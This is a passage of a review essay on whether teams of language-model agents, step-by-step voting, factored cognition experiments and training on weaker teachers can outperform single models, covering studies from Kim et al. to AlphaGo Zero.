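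*Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration*, the journal version of the study (2026), reports that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The table shows this pattern, with some exceptions. Debate helped a little with office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time, while a coordinator lowered performance on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded 34.4 per cent of the time.

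The exact threshold is uncertain. Kim and colleagues calculated it by dividing one regression coefficient by another. The first, the effect of the number of agents, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second measures whether adding agents helps less when the single agent is better. It is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but Kim and colleagues treat it only as a tendency after allowing for correlation between results from the same benchmark. The threshold correctly described about 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark on software repair and command-line tasks, but each pairing used only 20 tasks.

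The paper's figures for error amplification, 17.2 for independent workers and 4.4 for a team with a coordinator, are estimates of the extra work caused by failures of coordination, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. They are not ratios of failure rates. Independent workers failed about 63 per cent of tasks and single agents about 53 per cent, a ratio of only 1.2. Once the regression included other measures of coordination, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance.

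The full regression explains 37 per cent of the variation in unseen results (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 per cent. The full regression is more useful for choosing between arrangements. It picked the best of the five for 87 per cent of the held-out configurations, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. It predicts success rates poorly for kinds of task not in its data.

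Kim and colleagues also tried teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while debates among copies of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Communication grows faster than the number of agents. By their estimate, ten agents would need about 157 turns for a task that takes one agent seven, so a fixed budget would leave very little for each turn.

Mixing models didn't overcome these limits. Among 13 mixed teams on the web research task, those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model, and those that debated scored 2.0 points above them. Teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator generally did better than teams with weak workers and a strong coordinator.

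### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do better than a team that uses the same amount of computation. Let C be everything the single agent can see, Y the right answer, and M the messages that reach the agent giving the team's final answer. The team produces M from C, so anyone who has C could produce the same messages and give the same answer. The lowest possible error rate from C therefore can't be higher than the lowest possible error rate from M. This follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing can't add information: I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much information one variable gives about another.

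The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. It also leaves out the work of extracting information from that context. For example, a 600-digit number determines its prime factors, but a message stating them would still greatly help someone who had to find them.

Tran and Kiela limited the tokens each system could use for reasoning. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and two Gemini 2.5 models on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two question sets that require linking several facts. The table shows accuracy averaged over the eight combinations of model and question set. In the chain, a planner divided the question into steps for successive workers.

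| Thinking tokens | One agent | Chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

None of the systems could reason usefully with only 100 tokens. With 500 or more, the single agent had the highest average score, but its lead over debate shrank to less than a percentage point at the largest budgets. Debate scored higher in some individual comparisons. With 5,000 tokens, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0 per cent on MuSiQue in a debate and 41.9 per cent alone. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to consider possible ambiguities and interpretations before answering, its score rose to 45.5 per cent, which removed most of the difference.

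Sajjadi Mohammadabadi rechecked these results and counts the chain as one agent's reasoning split into several calls. Excluding the chain changes the average difference between teams and single agents from −0.7 to +0.2 percentage points. Debate's small advantage comes from the 100-token budget, and at the other five budgets it trailed single agents by an average of 1.4 points. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests, namely that dividing these questions into a chain of steps hurt performance, while debate nearly tied with single agents.

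The single agent and the chain often solved different questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 1,000 thinking tokens, answered 1,175 MuSiQue questions both as a single agent and as a chain. Both were right on 265, only the single agent on 124 and only the chain on 72. Picking the correct answer whenever either was right would have scored 39 per cent, compared with the single agent's 33. When only the chain was right, it had typically considered about twice as many people, places and other named things. When only the single agent was right, the chain had often drifted away from the question. Two attempts by a single agent might have solved different questions just as often, so this isn't evidence that the chain can solve questions a single agent can't.

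To test what happens when an agent can't use its context well, Tran and Kiela damaged the text that Qwen3-30B received. When they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the chain of agents. At 70 per cent, the chain did clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect, but the chain didn't overtake the single agent when they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences. Dividing up the work may therefore help with corrupted text, but this kind of damage is artificial, and the benefit didn't extend to ordinary distractions.

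Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's larger audit found a similar pattern. Across 474 comparisons in eight studies, teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points below a single model that could draw several samples or had a matched budget. The gap was 1.2 points in comparisons where the original study had explicitly matched some resource. Teams were ahead by more than the expected noise in 35 comparisons and behind by more than that in 171. But six of the audit's nine studies set out to check claims about multi-agent systems sceptically, so its sample probably isn't typical of the field.

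### When each agent knows something different

Communication is most likely to help when each agent holds facts that the others need. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with questions about choosing between four candidates. All five agents, copies of Llama 3.1 8B, saw four facts favouring the wrong candidate. Another six facts favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them. The agents could have found the right answer by pooling what they knew.

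After a debate, the five agents chose the right candidate 18.2 per cent of the time, compared with 7.7 per cent when they voted without discussion. A vote among 30 answers produced without discussion, which used about as many tokens as the debate, was right 1.0 per cent of the time. Adding votes lowered accuracy because each agent's facts pointed to the wrong candidate. But a random choice would have been right 25 per cent of the time, and a single agent that saw all the facts was right 92.5 per cent of the time, using about a thirtieth of the tokens.

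The agents rarely told each other enough. All of them shared all their private facts on only 6 per cent of the questions. They also reinforced one another's mistakes. An agent that favoured the wrong candidate changed its mind only 4.4 per cent of the time when its four peers favoured that candidate too, compared with 63 per cent when it read irrelevant messages instead of theirs.

A model that reasons better doesn't necessarily share more information. In a smaller test with 50 questions, DeepSeek-R1 14B answered every question correctly when it saw all the facts, but teams of its copies got none right when the facts were split between them. The model did most of its reasoning in text that the other agents couldn't read. These were small models on an artificial task, and stronger models with better instructions might do much better. But the results show that a team can fail even when its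 members together hold all the necessary information and one of them could have solved the problem with it.

### Longer chains and more capable models

The most favourable results come from the streaming chains of Yang and colleagues. They tested GPT-5.4, with thinking mode off, on problems from the 2026 HMMT mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from 58.3 per cent with two agents to 68.2 per cent with 64. When each of the 64 agents also divided its reasoning into more steps, accuracy reached 73.5 per cent. In the main comparison, a single agent scored 40.5 per cent.

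Yang and colleagues think this works because the first steps of a solution tend to be more reliable than the last. An agent that receives the early steps first can start reasoning before it reads the less reliable later ones. When they corrupted only the last steps, streaming did 24 percentage points better than waiting for the complete solution. The chain can also carry out more steps in a row than one short answer allows, which should help with problems that must be solved step by step.

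This is good evidence that a team can keep improving as it grows well beyond the sizes at which other teams peaked. But the 64 agents had far more computation than two agents, and the single agent received only the question. Finding out how much of the gain depends on communication would also require comparing the chain with one agent that thinks for much longer and with a vote among many separate solutions. Showing that the chain can solve problems a single agent can't would require giving a single agent thousands of attempts at each problem that only the chain solved.

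Some of the single-agent scores also look low. Working alone with thinking enabled, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 66.3 per cent across eight benchmarks, slightly below GPT-5.4's 67.2 per cent without thinking. In a chain of four agents that streamed their steps, Claude averaged 81.7 per cent. If the single agent wasn't using its full ability, part of the gain came from correcting that.

Less capable models may not benefit at all from communicating. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model speak in turn for three rounds. Each copy read the whole conversation so far, and the first copy gave the final answer. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got steadily worse as more copies joined. Models with 70 or 72 billion parameters tended to improve at first and then decline, although on some subjects they lost accuracy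 from the start.

Long conversations might be harder to read, so Li and colleagues added neutral text to keep the length the same for every team size. Scores still rose and then fell as teams grew. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8 per cent with two agents, 72.5 per cent with four and 64.7 per cent with eight. These figures are rough because each comes from 17 questions asked three times, and the drop from four agents to eight is only four answers out of 51. The general rule that capable teams' scores rise and then fall is also partly true by definition, because Li and colleagues apply it only to teams that match or beat a single agent at two or more sizes.

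The finding that groups need capable members can be consistent with the finding that stronger agents gain less. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model, a team's accuracy moves towards u/(u + v). A weak model may rarely recognise a good correction (say, u is 5 per cent) and often give up a right answer (v is 20 per cent). Its accuracy then moves towards 20 per cent, so discussion hurts it if it starts at 30. With the earlier values of 30 and 10 per cent, a more capable model gains from discussion as long as it starts below 75 per cent. A still stronger model that starts at 90 has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose, so discussion would lower its accuracy unless it has also become harder to mislead. Discussion would then help most when agents can recognise a good solution but often can't find one alone.

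Whether a model is in this position also depends on the task. The large models that Li and colleagues used sometimes gained from discussion on college-level questions, but on the much harder AIME competition problems, copies talking to each other did far worse than a single agent writing out its reasoning. The copies broke the solution into disconnected pieces and didn't correct one another's errors.

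Differences in computing budgets explain some of the remaining disagreement. The threshold of about 45 per cent that Kim and colleagues found applies to teams that share roughly one agent's budget. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, each additional agent added computation, and GPT-5.4 improved even on tasks it already did very well alone. On a test of predicting what a program will do, it scored 92.5 per cent alone and 99.3 per cent in a chain of four.

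## Experiments that divide a problem into small steps

In most of the experiments so far, each agent took on the whole problem or a large part of it. A group could instead divide the problem into pieces so small that each member can finish one in a few minutes without having to understand the whole. If people could divide every hard problem this way, enough workers of limited ability could solve any of them.

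### Factored cognition

The AI researcher Paul Christiano built a proposal for safe AI around dividing problems into small steps. One person receives a hard question and has a short time, perhaps fifteen minutes, to work on it. They can take notes, write an answer or ask simpler questions. Other people answer those questions under the same time limit and can ask their own. The first person then combines the answers.

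This approach is called factored cognition. Christiano calls its effect capability amplification, because a person with many helpers should answer harder questions than the same person alone. In the full scheme, a model learns to imitate the whole group, and copies of that model serve as the helpers in the next round. The hope is that people could trust such a system more than other powerful AI, because it would reason in steps they endorse.

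Ought, a nonprofit organisation that tested the idea, collected questions that suit it. One example from Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) is how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a frog about eight millimetres long. With round numbers made up for illustration, the tree of questions might look like this:

- How many cells are in the frog? (48 million)
  - What is the frog's volume? (48 cubic millimetres)
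    - How long, wide and high is its body? (8, 3 and 2 millimetres)
  - What is the volume of one cell? (a millionth of a cubic millimetre)

The worker who looks up the frog's length doesn't need to know what a cell is, but someone had to think of dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. Supporters of factored cognition reply that workers can ask for the method too. The first sub-question could be "How should we estimate the number of cells?", and other workers could then carry out the method given in the answer.

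*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) formally defines problems that divide into sub-questions. Each such problem has a fixed rule that produces the right answer to a question from the right answers to its q sub-questions. Dividing repeatedly creates a tree of questions, and visiting every question at the bottom of a tree with d levels takes q^d queries. With ten sub-questions per question and six levels, that is a million questions, or 250,000 hours of work at fifteen minutes each. The definition assumes the combining rule is given and does not cover how to find it.

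### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) doubts that such a group could become much more capable than its members. He imagines workers who each run for one day. They start knowing only arithmetic and are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asks how a system of such workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives.

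Yudkowsky chose this example because it has no obvious everyday comparison. People can understand a second derivative as acceleration, but he doesn't think a metaphor could explain the whole method well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. Even if one could, someone who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

The workers could blindly carry out an algorithm that does the inventing for them, but someone else would have had to write it. The workers would be doing the same job as an immortal dog that has learned to operate a computer. Yudkowsky also wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever discover fire or invent the wheel, however many of them there were.

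Christiano conceded that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he expected that people who each had only a short time would still eventually converge on good enough answers. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and he wanted to settle this by experiment, using simple tasks for which they expected different results. He wouldn't use the task of developing Hessian-free optimisation, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

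Simple workers with shared memory can provably carry out any algorithm, but that leaves open Yudkowsky's question of how they would find the algorithm. The answer depends largely on how well they can pass on what they understand. If one worker leaves notes from which the next can learn calculus in a morning, later workers will get further than earlier ones. But if even the best explanation takes more than a day to absorb, no worker will have time to understand it, and adding workers won't help.

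### Experiments with people

Ought ran a small test of this in 2018, which Goldhaber and Evans (2020) describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. They recruited 103 programmers to work on 40 puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require some programming. Each player had ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. The players had to work out for themselves how to divide up each puzzle, and they solved four of the 40.

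The failure is less clear than it sounds, because the players spent only 48 hours on the puzzles in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, so many of the puzzles got no more time than a single person might have used. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than the usual way of working.

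Individual chains are more informative. In one, forty-one players worked on a puzzle in turn, and a one-line bug remained at the end, probably because nobody could track it down in ten minutes. One participant later recalled ten-page documents with no clear next step, and a few puzzles where reading earlier attempts took the full ten minutes. The same participant made the most progress when the next job was obvious, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers for one puzzle, which didn't require understanding the rest of the problem.

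Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions that were closer to Christiano's proposal. In each, seven to ten people divided questions into sub-questions, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work. Most of the questions were reading-comprehension exercises from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. According to Ought (2018), exercises that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve them reliably with more time and practice. Factored cognition so far seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" to Ought, but it thought the sessions probably hadn't reached the hardest part.

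In 2019, Ought switched from producing answers to judging them, partly because dividing up any interesting task had required extremely large trees of subtasks. In the new experiments, two experts read a music review and gave a judge different answers to a question about it. One expert was honest and the other tried to mislead. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. The experts gave competing answers to each of these questions, and another judge chose between them in the same way.

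These trees also became very large. One was still unfinished after two months, although 22 people had worked on 195 assignments. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people played to win, but both participants and staff found them hard to devise. It concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, needed to concentrate on the problem. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's objection, because it suggests that dividing up a problem can take more skill than solving the pieces.

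In Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), experts read a film review, made a true or false claim about it, and broke the case for the claim into steps that they supported with short quotations. Other experts added quotations meant to undermine these steps. Each judge saw a single step, and a claim passed only if the judges accepted all of its steps. Under this rule, if judges independently accept each sound step 90 per cent of the time, a sound argument of four steps passes only 66 per cent of the time.

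Judges who saw a claim without any evidence did no better than chance. With arguments that averaged about four steps, the method classified 69 per cent of 49 claims correctly. But Ought chose the cut-offs for this result after seeing the data, and the same kind of tuning raised accuracy to 55 per cent for judges who saw no evidence. With different cut-offs, accuracy with the full arguments also fell to 55 per cent. Judges disagreed so much about individual steps that Ought called the method brittle.

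Some mistakes arose because the evidence didn't fit into small pieces. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called its characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults, but the clues to their age were scattered through the text and hard to fit into a short quotation. Other reviews conveyed an opinion over a whole paragraph without stating it in any one sentence. Ought expected larger trees to help with this, but its results didn't show whether the longer arguments worked better than one-step ones.

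Ought later turned to forecasting and to Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds and summarises papers. Ought's experiments are only weak evidence against factored cognition, because supporters expected that solving very hard problems this way would take far larger trees of subquestions, with machines rather than small groups of people doing most of the work.

### Voting on every step

Machines can work through large trees of subproblems at little expense, but every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. In an early experiment, EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on nested arithmetic problems. With one level of nesting, the model solved 66 per cent of the problems when it worked step by step and 15 per cent when it had to answer directly. With three levels, it solved 17 and 1.6 per cent respectively. Working in steps helped at every level,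 but errors still led to wrong answers on most of the longer calculations.

A vote on every step can prevent this. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps, a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent.

| Answers per step | Chance that the majority is wrong on a step | Chance that all 1,000 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.004% |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 | 74% |
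| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

Making five times as many calls thus raises the chance of success from almost zero to almost 100%. Voting only on the final results would be far less efficient, since only about one complete chain in 23,000 would be free of errors.

Like any majority vote, a vote on each step makes an error more likely when the model usually gets that step wrong. If the model has a success rate of 40 per cent on even one step, a chain with five votes per step will fail about two times in three.

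### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried voting on every step of the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Leading models in 2025 could usually manage five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves.

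The researchers gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. Each call received the previous move, the current position and a rule for choosing the next move. It returned its move and the new position, and both went to the next call.

For every move, the system kept collecting answers until one was three votes ahead of all others. It discarded answers that were longer than about 750 tokens or had the wrong format, because these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

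If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At 99 per cent accuracy on each move, requiring a lead of three votes gives only a 34 per cent chance of solving the whole puzzle, while a lead of four gives 99 per cent. GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error in 1,000 moves, so a lead of three was enough. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

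A less accurate model can also succeed, but it needs more answers per step. The average number is about k/(2p − 1), where k is the required lead and p is the model's accuracy on each step. For a 95 per cent chance of solving the whole puzzle, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time needs a lead of eight and about ten answers per step. One that is right 60 per cent of the time needs a lead of 42 and about 210 answers.

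By this formula, the actual run took a little over three million calls, not counting discarded answers. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that the other commercial models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more. Some reasoning models made fewer errors per move, but not few enough to justify their price. The votes on one move can run in parallel, but the million moves must run one after another.

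The steps have to be small because voting works only if separate answers often match exactly. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves instead of one, with 99 per cent accuracy on each move, the cost would be about 17,000 times as high. Even this estimate favours longer pieces of work, because it assumes that the wrong answers compete as a single alternative.

The model's errors were nearly but not fully independent. When the researchers ran it twice on 10,000 sample moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two answers for a move were both wrong more often than expected from independent errors. Discarding suspicious answers removed some of these cases.

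One move took 18 votes to decide. In the two main wrong answers, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and chose the same illegal move. But the answers gave different positions after the move, so the system counted their votes separately. If the positions had matched, the combined votes would have brought the mistake closer to beating the right answer.

Meyerson and colleagues call their result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that the group solved a problem that a single agent can't. A model that makes one error per thousand moves has less than a one in 10^434 chance of making a million moves in a row without a mistake. Compared with a lone model that writes out every move without correction, the group can solve longer problems, entirely because each step is more reliable.

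The advantage disappears if the lone model can use tools, because a short program solves the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, but they wanted to study how models carry out long tasks. All the calls went to the same model, so the benefit came from small steps, fresh starts and voting, not from combining different abilities.

A later theoretical paper, *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), treats the experiment as an example of a general principle. If agents divide a long task and cross-check each part, the overall error can stay near zero even over a very long chain of steps. The theory fits the experiment only loosely, because it assumes sound local checks, while the Hanoi system relies on repeated random samples. It also doesn't cover ordinary debate, in which agents can be persuasive and wrong.

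### Who finds the steps?

In the million-move experiment, the researchers gave the model a rule for choosing each move. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move with another disk. Following this rule doesn't require planning or understanding why it works.

Models often suggest the same rule when nobody gives them one, so they could probably have supplied it themselves. But the rule is a standard solution to a famous puzzle, and knowing it is different from inventing it. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which produces a plan, from execution, which carries it out, and deliberately tested only execution. Their system is therefore an example of what Yudkowsky had already granted, that a group of workers can run an algorithm somebody else invented.

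The people in Ought's relays and SAT sessions had to find their own ways of dividing the problems, and they did much worse. The results aren't directly comparable, because those problems were also harder to divide and the participants had little time. Ought's first attempts to automate the task weren't very successful either. It trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, to split up estimation questions like the one about the frog, and the model's steps matched those of people only 15 per cent of the time. A similar system that split up factual questions and searched the web for answers to the parts answered about 30 per cent of the questions correctly.

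Meyerson and colleagues also tried letting models find the steps. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, some calls to GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results. Other calls voted on the proposals. The system repeated this on each part, up to a fixed depth, and used further votes to choose the answers. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers, better than a single agent in both cases. Having models find the steps is an improvement on having them follow a rule in the prompt, but many textbooks already teach methods for long multiplication.

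Other researchers let models design the whole team, including how to divide up the work. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) examined AFlow, a program that searches for effective ways to organise calls to a model. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and an open OpenAI model produced 14 final designs across five datasets. Seven of these only ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers, and four of those seven did worse than an ordinary vote.

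The same paper looked at MAS-Zero, which also designs its own teams and has a model choose among their results. GPT-5 mostly chose results from the first four methods, which were basic, over those from later designs. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* interprets this as a bias, although GPT-5's choices would also make sense if the later designs added little.

*EvoMAS* (2026) gives more encouraging examples. A model reads the records of a team's work, looks for the cause of its failures and changes the team. The starting teams included groups of identical workers and debaters. In one case, the model replaced six identical workers with two different solvers and a verifier. In another, it added a "decomposer" for a task whose steps had to happen in order. Models can therefore think of dividing a problem without being told to. But these are selected examples, and finding a division that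 works is much harder than thinking of dividing the problem.

Tran and Kiela's chain of agents also relied on a model, the planner, to find the steps. On average, the chain did worse than a single agent at every thinking budget except the smallest. The planner may have divided the questions poorly, or the questions may have been too short for dividing them to help much.

None of these experiments comes close to Yudkowsky's example. Testing it would require a problem whose solution the models couldn't have learned in training, and workers too limited to solve it alone even with many attempts. The group would have to invent the method as well as carry it out. Voting would also be harder to rely on. Meyerson and colleagues knew the correct move at every step, so they could check that GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough before they started. They couldn't do this for a method nobody has found yet,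 because its steps are unknown. Votes would also be harder to count, since two good ideas rarely match word for word.

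## Experiments that train one model on the work of many weaker ones

Voting, judging and division of labour need the whole group for every question. Researchers can instead train one new model on the group's work. That model then answers alone, and it can join the next group as a stronger member. If each generation were a little better than the last, weak learners could eventually produce a strong one that no group of the original learners could match.

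### A chess model that outplays its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Transcendence* that a language model trained on the games of weak chess players can play much better than any of them, although it learns by imitation. They trained small transformers on human games from the chess website Lichess, between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received only the text of the moves and the result, without a board or the rules. They lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

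The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should take about 95 per cent of the points. The model capped at 1500 didn't surpass its cap.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move with the probability it learned in training. Lower temperatures make the most likely moves even more likely, and close to zero the model always plays the most likely one. If 40 per cent of players find the best move in some position and the rest split evenly among six worse ones, a model that imitates them exactly plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. The standard way to apply a temperature τ is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale. The model then plays the best move 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 98 per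 cent at 0.25.

Choosing the most likely move therefore amounts to a majority vote among the players in the training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every expert contributes equally to each kind of position, a model that imitates them perfectly at normal temperature can't beat the best expert, because its expected score is the average of theirs. The models beat their caps at a temperature of 0.001, as this predicts. But a majority vote keeps the mistakes that most players share.

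Much of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used the chess program Stockfish to estimate the model's chance of winning after each possible move. Lowering the temperature raised this chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Avoiding a few blunders matters a lot over a whole game. Cutting a player's blunder rate from 5 to 2 per cent of moves raises the share of 38-move games without a blunder from 14 to 46 per cent.

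Zhang and colleagues think the model capped at 1500 failed to improve because its training games were less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who does. In common positions, the players' choices were most varied in the games capped at 1000 and least varied in those capped at 1500. But the common positions were mostly openings and endgames, because most middle-game positions occur only once. The researchers also didn't vary diversity while keeping the players' strength the same. Since models with two different caps both stopped at about 1500, the small transformers themselves might partly cause the limit.

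The gain is in reliability, because the model consistently chooses good moves that its teachers already choose fairly often. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts or develop new abstract reasoning.

### Combining different kinds of knowledge

The teachers may also be good at different things. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat all of them if each is an expert on some questions and guesses at random on the rest. Suppose each of ten experts knows the answers to a different tenth of the questions, and every question has 20 possible answers. Each expert alone gets 14.5 per cent right. In their combined answers to any question, the right answer appears 14.5 per cent of the time and each wrong one 4.5 per cent, so a model that always gives the most likely answer gets everything right.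 This is a reach gain from pooling knowledge, as in the puzzle with three coin flips, but it depends on the experts' guesses being spread across the possible answers.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can surpass its sources. In skill denoising, it averages out their errors, as in chess. In skill selection, it follows whichever source is good at the question. In skill generalization, it answers questions that no single source can, such as by combining facts that different sources know. They study all three with simulated experts who each know part of a network of facts, and find that several kinds of diversity in the training data help. Skill generalization is the closest of the three to many limited reasoners producing a better one, although combining stored facts is much easier than inventing a method.

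The theory behind the chess result also assumes that a model will be used on the same kinds of positions it was trained on. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests chess models on boards unlike those they trained on and on variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. It reports that the models can recombine what they have learned, but a chess variant is still far from a new kind of problem.

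In other experiments, a strong model learns from a weak teacher's labels and ends up better than the teacher, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a method meant to improve this by learning when to trust the teacher, and tests it on chess puzzles, among other tasks. However, the student usually has more ability than the teacher from the start, so its success can show that weak labels are enough to bring out an existing ability. It doesn't show that weak learners can create one.

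### Weak labels for the hardest problems

A model can also learn from its own output, but without any selection it tends to get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, asked how much outside help is enough to prevent this. Their method repeats the following steps:

1. The current model writes k answers to every training problem, and a check marks each answer right or wrong.
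2. Correct answers go into the training data.
3. Problems without a correct answer go to a "weak labeler", which could be a person or another program. It must answer at least a fraction β of them correctly, but nobody needs to know which ones.
4. The labeler's answers go into the training data too, including the wrong ones, and the model trains on the enlarged collection.

Once the labeler gets a hard problem right, the next model has a reasonable chance of reproducing the answer. If it does, the answer passes the check, and every later round adds another correct copy. Each round, the share of problems that still need the labeler falls to at most 1 − β times its previous value. With β = 0.1, it falls below 1 per cent within 44 rounds.

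Amin and colleagues prove that if the labeler's answers are given weight ε, the model's error rate on the training problems falls, with high probability, to ε or less after about (ln(2/ε) + 2)/β rounds. When β = 0.1, the labeler can be wrong nine times in ten, and the theorem's guarantee of a 1 per cent error rate on 7,000 problems requires 74 rounds, with 175 answers per problem in each round.

They compare this with boosting, which also concentrates on past failures. But they reverse boosting's assumptions by taking the labels to be weak and the learner to be strong enough to fit any training data exactly.

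The guarantee has the same weakness as boosting, because it requires the labeler to keep its success rate on whatever problems remain, however hard. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people would probably answer the easiest problems first and then do much worse on the rest. They hope a better model would help by giving people nearly correct drafts to repair. The theorem also assumes a perfect check of the model's answers. It covers only the training problems, so a model could satisfy it by memorising the answers without becoming better at reasoning.

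Results on new problems are therefore more informative. Amin and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on school-level word problems (GSM8K) and short Python programming tasks (MBPP). The table shows its accuracy on problems it had not trained on. The methods that use its own answers ran for five rounds.

| Training data | Word problems | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9% | 27.4% |
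| Human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| All its own answers | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Only its own correct answers | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Correct answers and weak labels for random problems | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| Correct answers and weak labels for failed problems | 44.6% | 32.8% |

On word problems, the full method doubled the original model's accuracy and did better than training on human solutions. It drew twice as many answers per round as the method that kept only correct answers, which gave it an advantage in that comparison. With the same number of answers, concentrating on failures raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over choosing problems at random. On programming, concentrating on failures didn't help, perhaps because there were only 374 training problems.

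The weak labeler was another copy of the original Gemma model. It made more attempts at each problem when fewer problems remained. No more capable model supplied answers. But the labels were more accurate than the theory requires. In the version shown in the table, the researchers used an answer key to select the labeler's correct answers whenever it had found any. In another version, half the labels were wrong, and accuracy on word problems was still 43.8 per cent.

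A weak model with an answer key can thus train itself to do much better on new problems of the same kind. This looks like another reliability gain, since the original model could already solve 62.6 per cent of the training word problems at least once in eight attempts, and the trained model's accuracy on new problems was still well below that figure.

### Search, training and a clear winner

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, went much further. Given a position, its neural network assigns each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Both are poor at first, but before each move the program searches through possible continuations, starting with moves the network favours. It evaluates the positions they lead to and spends more time on the lines that look best. Together, many weak evaluations give a better choice of move than the network's first guess.

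The program then plays against itself and trains the network to predict both the moves that the search chose and the winner of the game. The improved network makes the next search better, which provides better training data for the next network. DeepMind (2017) describes the gain from each round as small, but the gains added up. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero started from random play, used no human games, became superhuman and won 100–0 against the earlier version that had defeated a world champion.

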